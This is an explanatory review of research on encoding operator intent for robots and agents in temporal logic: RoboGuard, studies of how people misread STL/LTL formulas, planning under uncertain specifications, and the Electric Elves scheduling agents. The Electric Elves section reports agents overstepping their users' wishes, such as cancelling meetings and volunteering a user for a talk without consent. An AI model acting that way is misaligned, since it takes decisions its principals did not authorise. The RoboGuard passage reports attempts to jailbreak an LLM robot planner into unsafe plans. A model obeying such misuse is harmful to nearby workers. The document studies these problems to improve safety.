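1. A separate LLM receives general safety rules, a list of the robot's abilities and its current map. It never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't talk it out of the rules. It turns each rule into a temporal-logic formula for the present surroundings.
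2. Ordinary software builds an automaton from the formulas and runs the proposed plan through it. If the plan satisfies them, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise the software replaces it with one that does.

On the industrial site, the rule "never block an exit" might become

G(not goto(south_door))

This could prevent a robot from parking in the crew's exit even if the operator hadn't thought of it when she gave her instructions. But the map has to show that the south door is an exit, and the LLM has to apply the rule to it.

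Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with a wheeled robot and a planner based on GPT-4o, in simulation and in the real world. When users deliberately tried to make the robot do harm, it carried out 92.3 per cent of unsafe plans without RoboGuard and under 2.5 per cent with it. The researchers report that RoboGuard didn't reduce performance on safe plans. This is a large improvement on a demanding test, but the percentages describe deliberate misuse, not accident rates in ordinary work.

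The proof covers only the second stage. It shows that every plan the software releases satisfies the formulas, whatever the user or the planner does. The researchers acknowledge that safety still depends on whether those formulas match the designer's understanding of what is safe. If the first LLM leaves out the south door, the second stage will approve a plan to park there.

The formulas also describe the robot's actions, such as going to a region, not people's exact movements. "Go to the tank" can pass every check a moment before the technician runs across the route, so a robot would still need something like Robot A's braking rule at a lower level. The software may also be less flexible than the article suggests. Ravichandran and colleagues say that it follows the user's wishes as closely as safety permits, but the algorithm they print either accepts a whole plan or falls back on the safety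 formulas. The operator could therefore lose the rest of a long inspection round because of one unsafe stop.

### Injuries and near misses

The evidence looks different when the results are sorted by what the researchers observed:

| Outcome | Results |
|---|---|
| Violations or failures in a model or simulation | Guo and colleagues: the robot stayed out of a forbidden room. Sheetz and colleagues: the planner solved 350 of 400 tasks. Ravichandran and colleagues: far fewer unsafe plans |
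| Violations or failures on hardware | Yu and colleagues: one demonstration without a reported collision. Sheetz and colleagues: 10 successes in 12 trials. Ravichandran and colleagues: tests on one type of robot |
| Injuries or near misses at work | None |

None of these results comes from a workplace where someone counted injuries or near misses, so they provide no direct evidence that formal models of intent have made workers safer. Such models plausibly can, because a robot that stops in time is less likely to hit someone, and an engineer who finds a hazard in a model can remove it before anyone is exposed. But a site could also become more dangerous if managers trusted a proof so much that they let people work closer to the robots.

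Direct evidence would take a long time to collect because serious injuries are rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a site has fewer than one injury in 10,000 shifts, researchers would need about 30,000 shifts without an injury. Ten sites working three shifts a day would take almost three years. Finding out whether the formal model had reduced injuries would take longer, since researchers would also need similar sites that used the same robots without it. The robots would have to be the same because a robot can protect people just by going into a radioactive room in their place, however its instructions are written.

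Near misses are more common, and robots that run on STL could help record them. Robot A's software could log the shortest distance between the moving robot and any person in each shift, which would reveal a worsening trend before anyone was hurt. The log would miss anyone the scanner didn't detect and wouldn't flag a robot parked across an exit, so researchers would have to ask the crew about such cases.

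## Can people tell whether a formula says what they meant?

A proof that a robot obeys a rule is only useful if the rule is right, and someone has to judge that. Supporters of formal models often argue that people can do this because they can read a formula, but not the millions of numbers in a neural network. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal-logic specifications. Three cited research on human understanding, but none applied it, and none tested the claim on anyone except the authors. Siu and colleagues therefore ran their own test.

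### Judging the rules of a game

They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). Participants judged STL specifications for the blue team in a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 specifications from a pool of 60. There were three possible answers:

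- valid, because every plan that satisfies the specification wins;
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- invalid, because it permits a plan that loses.

Here is a simplified specification of this kind, which was not in the study:

F[0,20](at_flag and F[0,20] at_home) and G[0,30](red_distance ≥ 2)

A formula for a capture-the-flag game requires blue to reach the flag within 20 steps, get home within 20 more, and stay at least two squares from red for the first 30 steps. This specification is invalid because blue can satisfy it and still lose, although most of the runs that come to mind would win. For example, blue could take the flag at step 18, run into a red player at step 33 and get home at step 36. Requiring blue to keep its distance for the first 40 steps would fix the formula.

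Participants got an average of 13.6 out of 30 right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This is better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing at random among three answers, but worse than the roughly 50 per cent they would have scored by answering "valid" every time, since half of the specifications were valid.

Each specification appeared as a raw formula, an indented English translation or a decision tree. People tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. This suggests unfamiliar symbols weren't the main obstacle. The hard part may be thinking about every plan a rule permits, which is just as hard in English. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, though all were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

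### A tendency to approve

Participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that permitted a loss. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. If so, in the example above, a run that gets home safely at step 25 would have convinced them that the specification was valid.

Wrongly approving a bad formula is worse for safety than wrongly rejecting a good one, because the robot is then deployed with the flaw. A wrong rejection only wastes a few hours of an engineer's time.

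Familiarity with formal methods helped a little. Its correlation with the score was 0.28, so it accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in people's rankings. Familiarity was mostly self-rated, and the experiment didn't compare trained people with untrained ones, so it gives only a rough idea of what training achieves. People familiar with formal methods were also very confident, about equally so whether their answers were right or wrong. A site manager therefore couldn't use an expert's confidence to decide which approvals to trust.

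### Drawing examples before answering

The same research group then tried to improve people's judgement with active learning, a teaching method in which students work on a problem instead of just reading about it. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, simplified the game. Blue now had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50 per cent. There were three main groups:

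| Group | Task before answering | Accuracy (± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
| Drawing | Draw three winning runs to answer "valid", or one losing run to answer "invalid" | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | The same, but software rejected runs that broke the specification | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

All three groups beat chance, with an overall accuracy of 65 per cent, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly. Drawing took people much longer without clearly improving their answers. It didn't significantly change their average confidence, and no group was significantly more confident when right than when wrong. The comparison leaves out eight people who gave up, four of them in the control group.

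Part of the explanation may be that a single losing run that obeys the specification proves it invalid, while three winning runs prove very little, because a fourth might lose. When a specification was invalid, people who misjudged it were more likely than those who judged it correctly to have drawn runs that obeyed it. They had understood the rules well enough to follow them, but hadn't found a way to follow them and still lose.

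Some people may also have been right for the wrong reasons. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the runs broke the specification. If someone draws a losing run that the rules forbid and concludes from it that the rules are invalid, they will sometimes be right by luck.

The tendency to approve didn't clearly reappear in this experiment, as accuracy didn't differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. People had only two possible answers and made fewer judgements, and two of the groups had to do more drawing to answer "valid" than "invalid". Any of these changes might explain the difference, so the evidence for the bias comes mainly from the 2023 study.

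Suppose a reviewer who is right 65 per cent of the time, on correct and wrong formulas alike, judges 100 formulas, 10 of them wrong. She would catch six or seven of the wrong formulas and approve the rest, and she would also reject about 31 of the 90 correct ones. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy in this range unacceptable for most operational uses.

One participant described a promising strategy of imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and asking whether the rules would stop it. This directs attention to the worst run the rules permit instead of the most natural one.

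### Three common mistakes

Other researchers have looked more closely at what people get wrong. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their project after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and nobody in the audience pointed it out. Over two years, they surveyed students on an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. These are the shares of wrong answers in the later rounds:

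| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Three of the mistakes could easily occur on the industrial site.

**Leaving out "always".** An engineer wants robots to stay out of the loading bay whenever the crane is running, and writes

crane_on → not in_bay

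Without a G in front, the rule applies only at step 0. If the crane starts at step 1 with a robot underneath it, the run still satisfies the formula. Leaving out the G was the most common mistake when people wrote formulas.

**Thinking that "until" allows endless waiting.** Many people would read

(not report) U inspect

as "don't report before the inspection". On that reading, robots that sit at their charging station forever obey the rule. In LTL they violate it, because "until" also requires the inspection to happen. About half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven students in 2022 made this kind of mistake when explaining formulas, as did two of the researchers. Others made a different mistake about "until": they would think that in "lamp_on U inspect" the lamp has to go off when the inspection starts.

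**Thinking that "eventually" picks the first occasion.** An engineer wants a robot to sound its horn at exactly one step. Using X for "at the next step", she writes

F(horn and X G(not horn))

She takes this to mean that the robot is silent after the first blast. But F can refer to any step, so a robot that sounds its horn at steps 2, 5 and 9 and then stays silent satisfies the formula, thanks to step 9. The correct version is

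(not horn) U (horn and X G(not horn))

Four of the researchers' answers suggested this misunderstanding, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

A feasibility check can't catch the mistakes with "always" and "eventually", because they produce a formula that permits more than the engineer intended. It might catch a misreading of "until", which leads her to write a formula that is stricter than she realises.

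The surveys weren't a realistic test of engineering work. People answered abstract questions without the software they would normally use to check a formula, and all the students came from the same course. But even when an LLM writes the formula, someone has to read it, and 15 per cent of the researchers' explanations of short formulas were wrong. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed further groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) and again found mistakes among experts.

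Better teaching may help. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that uses this research to give learners practice suited to their weaknesses. *Tempus fugit* (2026) describes a game based on temporal logic. Hurley and colleagues tested only a single session, and note that much of the strong evidence for active learning comes from courses lasting at least a semester.

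### Showing behaviours instead of formulas

Software could show people what a formula permits when they struggle to imagine it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates example behaviours for a formula. The user compares them with what she had in mind, revises the formula and tries again. The researchers used it to write formulas for dangerous driving situations, and found it useful even though they had backgrounds in logic. This is encouraging, but the evidence is their own experience rather than a controlled test.

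The choice of examples matters a great deal. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) discusses formulas that hold trivially because the event they respond to never occurs. For instance, a quiet shift without casualties satisfies

G(casualty → F rescue)

but an operator who watches a recording of that shift will learn nothing about how the robots handle a rescue.

Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people runs that only just satisfy the formula, which have low robustness scores. If the rule is that robots stay at least three metres from the crew, the software might show a robot passing the crew at 3.01 metres. The operator may then realise that she wanted more room. She would be less likely to see a run in which a robot parks four metres away and blocks the crew's only exit, because that run scores +1 and no rule covers exits.

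Software can also find a run that one candidate formula allows and another forbids, and ask the operator whether that run is acceptable. For example, if the formulas differ on whether a report may be premature, the software can show her a run with a premature report. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) builds on this kind of question. Judging one behaviour at a time should be easier for the operator than judging every behaviour a formula permits, but the questions can only cover differences between the candidate formulas.

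Automatic counterexamples have a similar limit. In the capture-the-flag game, a program could have found the losing plans because the researchers had defined exactly what losing meant, but nobody has defined everything the operator on the industrial site would object to. Greenman and colleagues add that if the system and the formula share the same mistake, no counterexample will reveal it.

The evidence for diagrams is mixed. Decision trees were no better than formulas in the 2023 study. The team diagrams in StarCraft helped people follow a plan, but nobody had to look for mistakes in it.

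### Rules in plain language

A team could also do without formulas altogether. Feng, Zhao and Crisan (2026), in *IntentLint*, built a system of shared rules for data analysts who work with one another and with AI coding agents. Each rule has a plain-language description, an author, a severity level and a condition for when it applies. One default rule, for example, asks analysts to specify which statistical test they want. The system works like this:

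1. An analyst types a request for an AI agent.
2. An LLM compares the request with the team's rules and the current state of the analysis.
3. If there seems to be a conflict, the system warns her and suggests a clearer request before the agent writes any code.
4. The system may also propose a new rule based on her request, which she can accept, edit or reject.

Sixteen people with data-analysis experience spent 20 minutes on one task with IntentLint and 20 minutes on another with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They revised their requests 75 times with IntentLint and 40 times with Copilot. They gave IntentLint a median rating of 7 out of 7 for helping them detect errors and conflicts, compared with 2 for Copilot. They also reported thinking more carefully about their own reasoning with IntentLint (5.5 vs. 4). Their workload, measured with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, didn't differ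 significantly between the two tools.

These are mostly measures of what people felt and did. Feng and colleagues didn't set out to measure whether the analyses were better, and they didn't test whether people understood the rules. Participants also worked alone, on notebooks that stood in for colleagues' work.

Plain-language rules have no exact meaning, so an LLM has to decide when each one applies. In one study, two people judged 860 combinations of requests and rules. Their agreement with each other was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. The LLM's agreement with them averaged 0.86, but fell to 0.64 for one rule. The system also raised false alarms, for instance when two analysts had independently used the same variable name. Nobody can prove that an agent obeys such rules, because there is no formula to check its behaviour against.

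The positive reactions to IntentLint do not necessarily contradict the 2023 study, in which English was no better than formulas, because the tasks were different. Siu and colleagues asked people to consider every plan that a specification allowed, while IntentLint points out a possible conflict between one request and one rule. People may find the narrower question much easier, but they may also rely too much on the warnings. One participant said that the panels and warnings were now enough to judge whether the generated responses looked good, which would be risky if the relevant rule was missing.

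### From a grid to a worksite

Trained operators might do better than the people in these experiments. They know their site, they may have months of practice, and they can use simulators and ask colleagues. Most participants in the gridworld studies were new to the logic and the game, and had little to lose by making a mistake. For these reasons, Siu and colleagues don't apply their accuracy figures to real-world work.

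Real specifications are harder in other ways, though. In the game, the red players stood still and everyone knew what counted as winning. On the industrial site, the crew move around, a mission formula may be much longer, and the operator may not have decided what she wants in every situation. She may also read a formula less closely if the last fifty were fine, though neither study tested this.

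The two studies are strong evidence against the idea that anyone can check a system just because its rules are written in logic. They are much weaker evidence of how often a trained operator would miss a mistake, because only 13 people in the 2023 study were familiar with formal methods and only seven in Hurley and colleagues' study rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5. Knowing the logic may not be the most useful skill, and both research teams suggest looking at professions that specialise in finding loopholes, such as auditing and law.

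In a more informative experiment, operators would check formulas for a site they know, some of which contain planted errors. One group would see the formulas alone, and other groups would also see example behaviours or plain-language rules. The researchers would then count the errors each group caught and the correct formulas it rejected.

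## What happens when intent is ambiguous or changes?

Checking a formula against an operator's intent assumes that her intent is definite. "Inspect the tank, then report, and keep away from the crew" leaves open whether a robot may also send a report before the inspection. The original formula, F(inspect and F report) and G(not near_crew), allows the early report, and adding the clause (not report) U inspect forbids it. The right version depends on what the early report contains. A report that repeats last month's readings could mislead the operator, but she would probably want one warning her that a locked gate will delay the robot.

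### Five problems with a single formula

An early report is an example of one sentence that can be read in two ways. An operator's intent can also be incomplete, out of date or in conflict with what someone else wants.

| Problem | Example on the industrial site | What a planner committed to one formula does |
|---|---|---|
| Several readings | "Then report" may or may not rule out an early report | Follows the reading in the formula, even if the operator had the other in mind |
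| Unstated limit | Nobody mentioned keeping the exit clear | Treats a route that blocks the exit like any other |
| Unstated priority | The crew are working beside the tank all day, so no robot can inspect it from three metres away | Finds no plan, and has no basis for relaxing one requirement rather than another |
| Changed mind | The operator now wants the pump inspected first | Carries on with the tank until someone changes the formula |
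| Different people | The operator wants the inspection today, but the crew's supervisor wants no robots near the tank | Follows whichever formula it has; if an engineer joins both with "and", it finds no plan |

Asking the operator can settle which reading she meant. It helps less with a limit she has never thought about, unless the robot happens to ask about exits. When she changes her mind, she could answer a question about it, but the robot doesn't know it needs to ask. Taking the joystick may not help her either, because the shared controllers described earlier resist her near anything the old formula forbids. If the robot asks both the operator and the supervisor, their answers may be clear but conflict.

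### Giving each formula a probability

An agent can consider several formulas at once and estimate how likely each is to be the right one. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, by Shah, Kamath and colleagues, introduced a way for an agent to do this by watching people perform a task. Each candidate formula requires that certain conditions always hold, that certain events eventually happen, and that certain events happen in a particular order.

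In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), a demonstration that satisfies a formula with N clauses gives that formula a weight of 2^N, while one that breaks it gives it a very small weight, ε. The weight is 2^N because the clauses have 2^N possible combinations of true and false, the program treats these as equally likely beforehand, and only one makes the whole formula true.

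Suppose the robot has two candidates:

- **Any order:** F inspect and F report and G(not near_crew), which has three clauses.
- **Inspection first:** the same three clauses and (not report) U inspect, which makes four.

The operator demonstrates the job by steering a robot to the tank, recording the wall and then sending a report. Her run satisfies both formulas, so their weights are 8 and 16. If the robot began by treating them as equally likely, the stricter formula now has a probability of 16/24, or about 0.67. Each further demonstration in the same order doubles the odds, which brings the probability to 0.8 after two demonstrations and 0.97 after five.

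The reasoning is that she would probably vary the order sometimes if it didn't matter. But she may inspect first out of habit. The robot would then become almost certain of a rule she never intended, and more demonstrations of the same habit would only make it more certain.

The calculation also assumes that the person has one fixed formula in mind. Suppose she once demonstrated the job with an early report but no longer wants early reports. If ε is 0.001, that old run favours "any order" by 8 to 0.001, or 8,000 to 1. She would need to give 13 demonstrations in the new order before the stricter formula became more likely. A designer could have the program gradually discount old evidence, but it would then also lose rules that haven't changed.

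In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah (2021) extended the method to learn from bad examples as well as good ones. The inferred formulas were more than 90 per cent similar to the true ones. The program's assessments of a simulated-combat flying exercise, with friendly and hostile aircraft, were also similar to an expert commander's.

### Choosing a plan when the formula is uncertain

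A plan either satisfies a single formula or doesn't, but satisfying several formulas, each with its own probability, can be defined in more than one way. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, propose four criteria. The table applies them to two situations adapted from their examples. In the first, the operator may want the robot to visit the tank (probability 0.4), the gauge (0.35) or the pump (0.25), and the robot can visit all three. In the second, three formulas have probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and the robot can satisfy either the first or both of the others.

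| Criterion | The robot tries to satisfy | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | The most probable formula | Tank | The 0.8 formula |
| Maximum coverage | As many formulas as possible | All three | The two unlikely formulas |
| Minimum regret | The formulas with the highest total probability | All three | The 0.8 formula |
| Chance constrained, 30% risk | The most probable formulas that together reach at least 0.7 | Tank and gauge | The 0.8 formula |

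Minimum regret scores a plan by the total probability of the formulas it satisfies minus the total probability of those it breaks. In the second situation, a plan that satisfies only the most likely formula gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a plan that satisfies only the other two gets 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

Shah and colleagues tested three of the criteria on a robot arm that set a dinner table with eight objects. The arm had to stack a dinner plate, a small plate and a bowl in that order, and could place the other five objects at any time, which left 6,720 valid sequences. The researchers used beliefs that were inferred from 30 demonstrations and covered 25 formulas, with the true formula ranked only fourth.

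| Criterion | Formulas considered | Robot runs that broke a rule (of 20) | Simulated runs that broke a rule (of 20,000) | Different sequences in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, 30% risk | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, 10% risk | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the true ordering rules. A robot could satisfy it and still stack the dishes in the wrong order, which happened in about half of the simulated runs. Considering two more formulas removed nearly all the errors. None of the three was the true formula, but together they evidently covered the missing rule.

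The safer criteria made the robot less flexible. With minimum regret, it used under a third of the valid sequences because it followed rules that were probably unnecessary. This hardly matters on a dinner table, but on the industrial site, a robot that visits the gauge and the pump in case the operator meant them has to drive past the crew more often. The method also can't protect an exit if no candidate formula includes it.

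Shah and colleagues suggest maximum coverage for formulas that come from different experts, such as two cooks who disagree about how to set a table, but it would be a poor way to settle a dispute about safety. If the operator and the site manager want the inspection now and the crew's supervisor doesn't, the robot would satisfy two formulas and ignore the one that protects the people beside the tank. Probabilities don't help much either, because each person may mean exactly what they asked for, so somebody has to decide whose instruction takes precedence.

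### Asking with a demonstration

A robot can also ask the teacher directly about what it is unsure of. In the 2020 study, it performs the task in a way whose estimated chance of being acceptable is as close as possible to 50 per cent, and the teacher judges the result. For the tank, it would send an early report, because only one of the two candidate formulas allows this. If the operator accepts the run, the stricter formula becomes very unlikely.

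Shah and colleagues compared this with learning from demonstrations alone, using the same total number of runs. In simulation, the robots ended up about equally certain under both methods, but the robot that asked had beliefs closer to the true formula. A robot that learns only from demonstrations could therefore be confident in the wrong formula. The researchers suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations led the demonstration-only robot to adopt rules that were too strict.

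The researchers then had people teach a robot to set a table with five objects. Each person gave two demonstrations and judged three of the robot's attempts. For all 27 people whose results were analysed, the robot set the table correctly in every final test. Its most probable formula was exactly right for only 16 of them, so the robot could do the job without fully identifying the intent. But the researchers had told participants what to teach, so the study didn't test people who were undecided or changed their minds.

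A robot should try an action to learn whether it is allowed only when a mistake would do no harm. It shouldn't, for example, block the exit while the crew are inside to find out whether it may. On a worksite, it could show the operator a simulation instead.

### When is a question worth asking?

Questions take time and attention, so an agent needs a way to decide when to ask one. Let p be the probability that its best plan is wrong, C_error the cost of carrying out a wrong plan and C_ask the cost of a question. If the agent acts, its expected loss is p × C_error. If it asks and gets the right answer, it loses only C_ask. It should therefore ask when

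p × C_error > C_ask

If acting has a 20 per cent chance of an error that loses 10 units, it loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 units on average. Asking a question loses only 1 unit, so the agent should ask first. If the chance of error were 5 per cent, acting would lose only 0.5 units on average, so the agent should act without asking. Tambe's rule for sending messages has the same structure.

The probability p applies to the plan rather than to the formula. A robot may not know whether early reports are acceptable, but a plan without one satisfies both readings. The robot therefore has no reason to ask unless the operator would want an early report.

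People can also give wrong answers, perhaps because they are distracted. If that happens with probability r, asking has an expected cost of C_ask + r × C_error, and the rule becomes

(p − r) × C_error > C_ask

When r is 0.12, the left-hand side falls to 0.8 and the question is no longer worth asking. That doesn't make the original plan safe. If an error could injure someone, the robot should also consider stopping, which the choice between asking and acting leaves out.

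The hardest number to obtain is p. An agent that has overlooked the exit will underestimate its chance of being wrong and won't ask. ConformalNL2LTL has a similar weakness because it asks for help only when a language model's answers disagree.

### Learning when help will be useful

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a program to decide when a robot should ask a person for help, using records from 134 simulated exploration missions. The program learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person helped. It mostly asked when it predicted little progress without help, and more often when it predicted that help would work. A simpler rule would ask whenever the robot was in trouble, even if help was unlikely to be useful.

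Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while they checked the objects it had detected. Each completed three ten-minute missions: one without alerts, one with alerts based on fixed thresholds, and one with learned alerts. The fixed thresholds triggered an alert if, for example, the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned alerts |
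|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Recovery time | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| Usefulness of alerts | – | 5.21 | 5.29 |

The learned alerts significantly increased the area explored and reduced workload compared with both alternatives, so people did better with fewer interruptions. Recovery time, trust and perceived usefulness did not differ significantly.

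These requests concerned a stuck robot rather than the operator's intent. The program used the explored area to measure whether help had worked, but no sensor provides a comparable measure of whether a robot has understood someone. A robot could cover more ground after a question and still be exploring the wrong building. The study also didn't measure safety.

### Electric Elves

A person may not answer in time, and others may be waiting for the decision. This happened repeatedly with Electric Elves, the office assistants mentioned earlier. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011), written by the system's developers, describes how it managed meetings, presentations and lunch orders for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each person had an agent called Friday, which could tell the other agents that its user would be late, or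 volunteer its user to give a talk.

At first, each Friday learned rules from its user's past choices. It also learned when to leave a decision to the user, but then it would wait indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided by itself. This led to some costly mistakes:

- One agent cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
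- Another cancelled the group's weekly meeting when Pynadath didn't reply in time.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

The third agent correctly applied a rule it had learned from its user, but the rule did not account for the wishes of everyone else at the meeting.

The developers replaced the single handover with a strategy, a planned sequence in which control can pass back and forth. An agent might ask its user, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again and finally decide alone. To compare strategies, the developers calculated the expected quality of each decision, how likely the user was to reply at each moment, and what the delay would cost the team. These are their estimates for a small meeting when an active participant is still in the office:

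| Strategy | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Decide alone | 14.8 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | −277 |
| Ask, then decide alone if there is no reply | 41.9 |
| Ask, postpone the meeting, then decide alone | 42.05 |

Asking is by far the worst strategy if the agent waits indefinitely for an answer, but one of the best if it has a fallback. Postponing adds almost nothing here and lowers the estimate when the user is away from the department.

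Users could also set their own limits. Some prohibited their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required them to ask in certain situations. The agent then looked for the best strategy that respected these limits. This let people rule out a mistake without waiting for the agent to learn from making it.

About ten people used the agents from June to December 2000. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, and most users had about half their meetings delayed. The agents usually made at least half of those delays without asking. Scerri and colleagues report that the redesigned agents never repeated the serious mistakes, and that their remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a few minutes too early. This is an unusually long record of real use, but the developers were among the users and had no comparison group. Users also gave up some privacy, because the agents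 tracked their location and posted it on a web page. A retrospective, *Electric Elves* (2008), lists privacy and social norms among the problems the team hadn't anticipated.

As the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting rose, the agents at first asked for a decision more often. When it rose further, they asked less and made the decision themselves, even though they were not good at it. This is a worrying result for anyone who wants to use the same method around machinery. A poor decision in an office might cancel a meeting, but on an industrial site a robot might drive past the crew on its best guess because the operator is slow to answer. The designer would need to make stopping the fallback, or prohibit certain actions without a reply.

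### How the operator wants it done

Even if a robot knows exactly what the operator wants, it may have to choose between several acceptable ways of doing it. It could scan the tank slowly from the far side, or quickly from a spot just over three metres from the crew. Both plans satisfy the formula, but which is better depends on whether she cares more about speed or leaving the crew undisturbed.

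Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, argues that research has concentrated on what operators intend to do and neglected how they intend the team to do it. His model, Operationalized Intent, has two main parts. A hierarchy of quality goals represents what matters most in the current situation, and a list of execution constraints limits how the team may act. For the tank, it might look like this:

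| Situation | Quality goals, most important first | Execution constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | Leave the crew undisturbed; get clear pictures; finish quickly | Stay three metres from people |
| Suspected leak | Finish quickly; get clear pictures; leave the crew undisturbed | Stay three metres from people |

A suspected leak reverses the ranking but does not change the distance rule. The robot can change its behaviour without anyone rewriting the formula if it recognises the new situation and knows how she would rank the goals in it.

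Schneider tested whether an existing algorithm that predicts how someone would order a set of labels could estimate such rankings. He collected rankings from people who operated simulated remotely piloted aircraft in trials with events meant to change their priorities. He concludes that estimating this kind of intent is feasible, with accuracy he calls "heuristically acceptable". That supports the first step towards an agent that adapts to an operator's priorities, but it doesn't show that teams perform better or more safely with one.

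A ranking also doesn't show how much of one goal a person would give up for another. An operator who ranks clear images above speed may accept an extra five minutes for a clearer image, but not five hours. If the supervisor ranks the goals differently, the robot also needs a rule for whose ranking to use.

### What people think the agent wants

While a robot tries to work out what the technician intends, she is also trying to work out what the robot will do, and she will change her plans accordingly. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person and an agent who can't talk to each other and can put out a fire only if one fetches an extinguisher and the other goes to a hydrant. If the agent expects the person to go to the hydrant, which is closer, whatever the agent does, it will make the longer trip to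 the extinguisher. But if the person is watching, the agent can head for the hydrant and let the person infer that the extinguisher is still needed.

Yu and colleagues used a simple grid in experiments with close to 1,000 people. In one, 300 people watched short sequences of moves and guessed which of two goals each agent was heading for. When the agent took the shortest path or imitated ordinary human behaviour, people guessed correctly about 55 to 60 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then trained agents with a bonus for moves that would help an observer infer the right goal, and people identified those agents' goals significantly more often.

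In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five agents. A pair scored when both players reached matching goals, such as two stars, without colliding. The agent that took account of people's beliefs about its goal did significantly better than the other four, including one that modelled how people move but not what they believe.

The advantage depends on people paying attention to the agent. When simulated partners tried to infer the agent's goal, the belief-aware agent scored 0.77 and the agent with only a behaviour model scored 0.66. When the partners ignored the agent, the belief-aware agent scored lower, at 0.58 compared with 0.63. A technician concentrating on a jammed valve may be more like the partners that ignored the agent. The experiments involved no physical danger or written specifications, so they are evidence about coordination, not injuries.

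Hedging between formulas may make a robot's intent harder to read. If the robot takes a route suitable for inspecting either the tank or the pump, it keeps its options open, but the technician can't tell which one it will approach. She may guess wrong and step into its path. A light or a short spoken message could indicate the robot's destination more reliably than its route.

People's beliefs about an agent can also distort the evidence it learns from. Some users of Electric Elves began arriving a minute or two early for meetings, in case their agents decided they were late and postponed the meetings. An agent that learned from those arrivals might infer that its user liked to be early.
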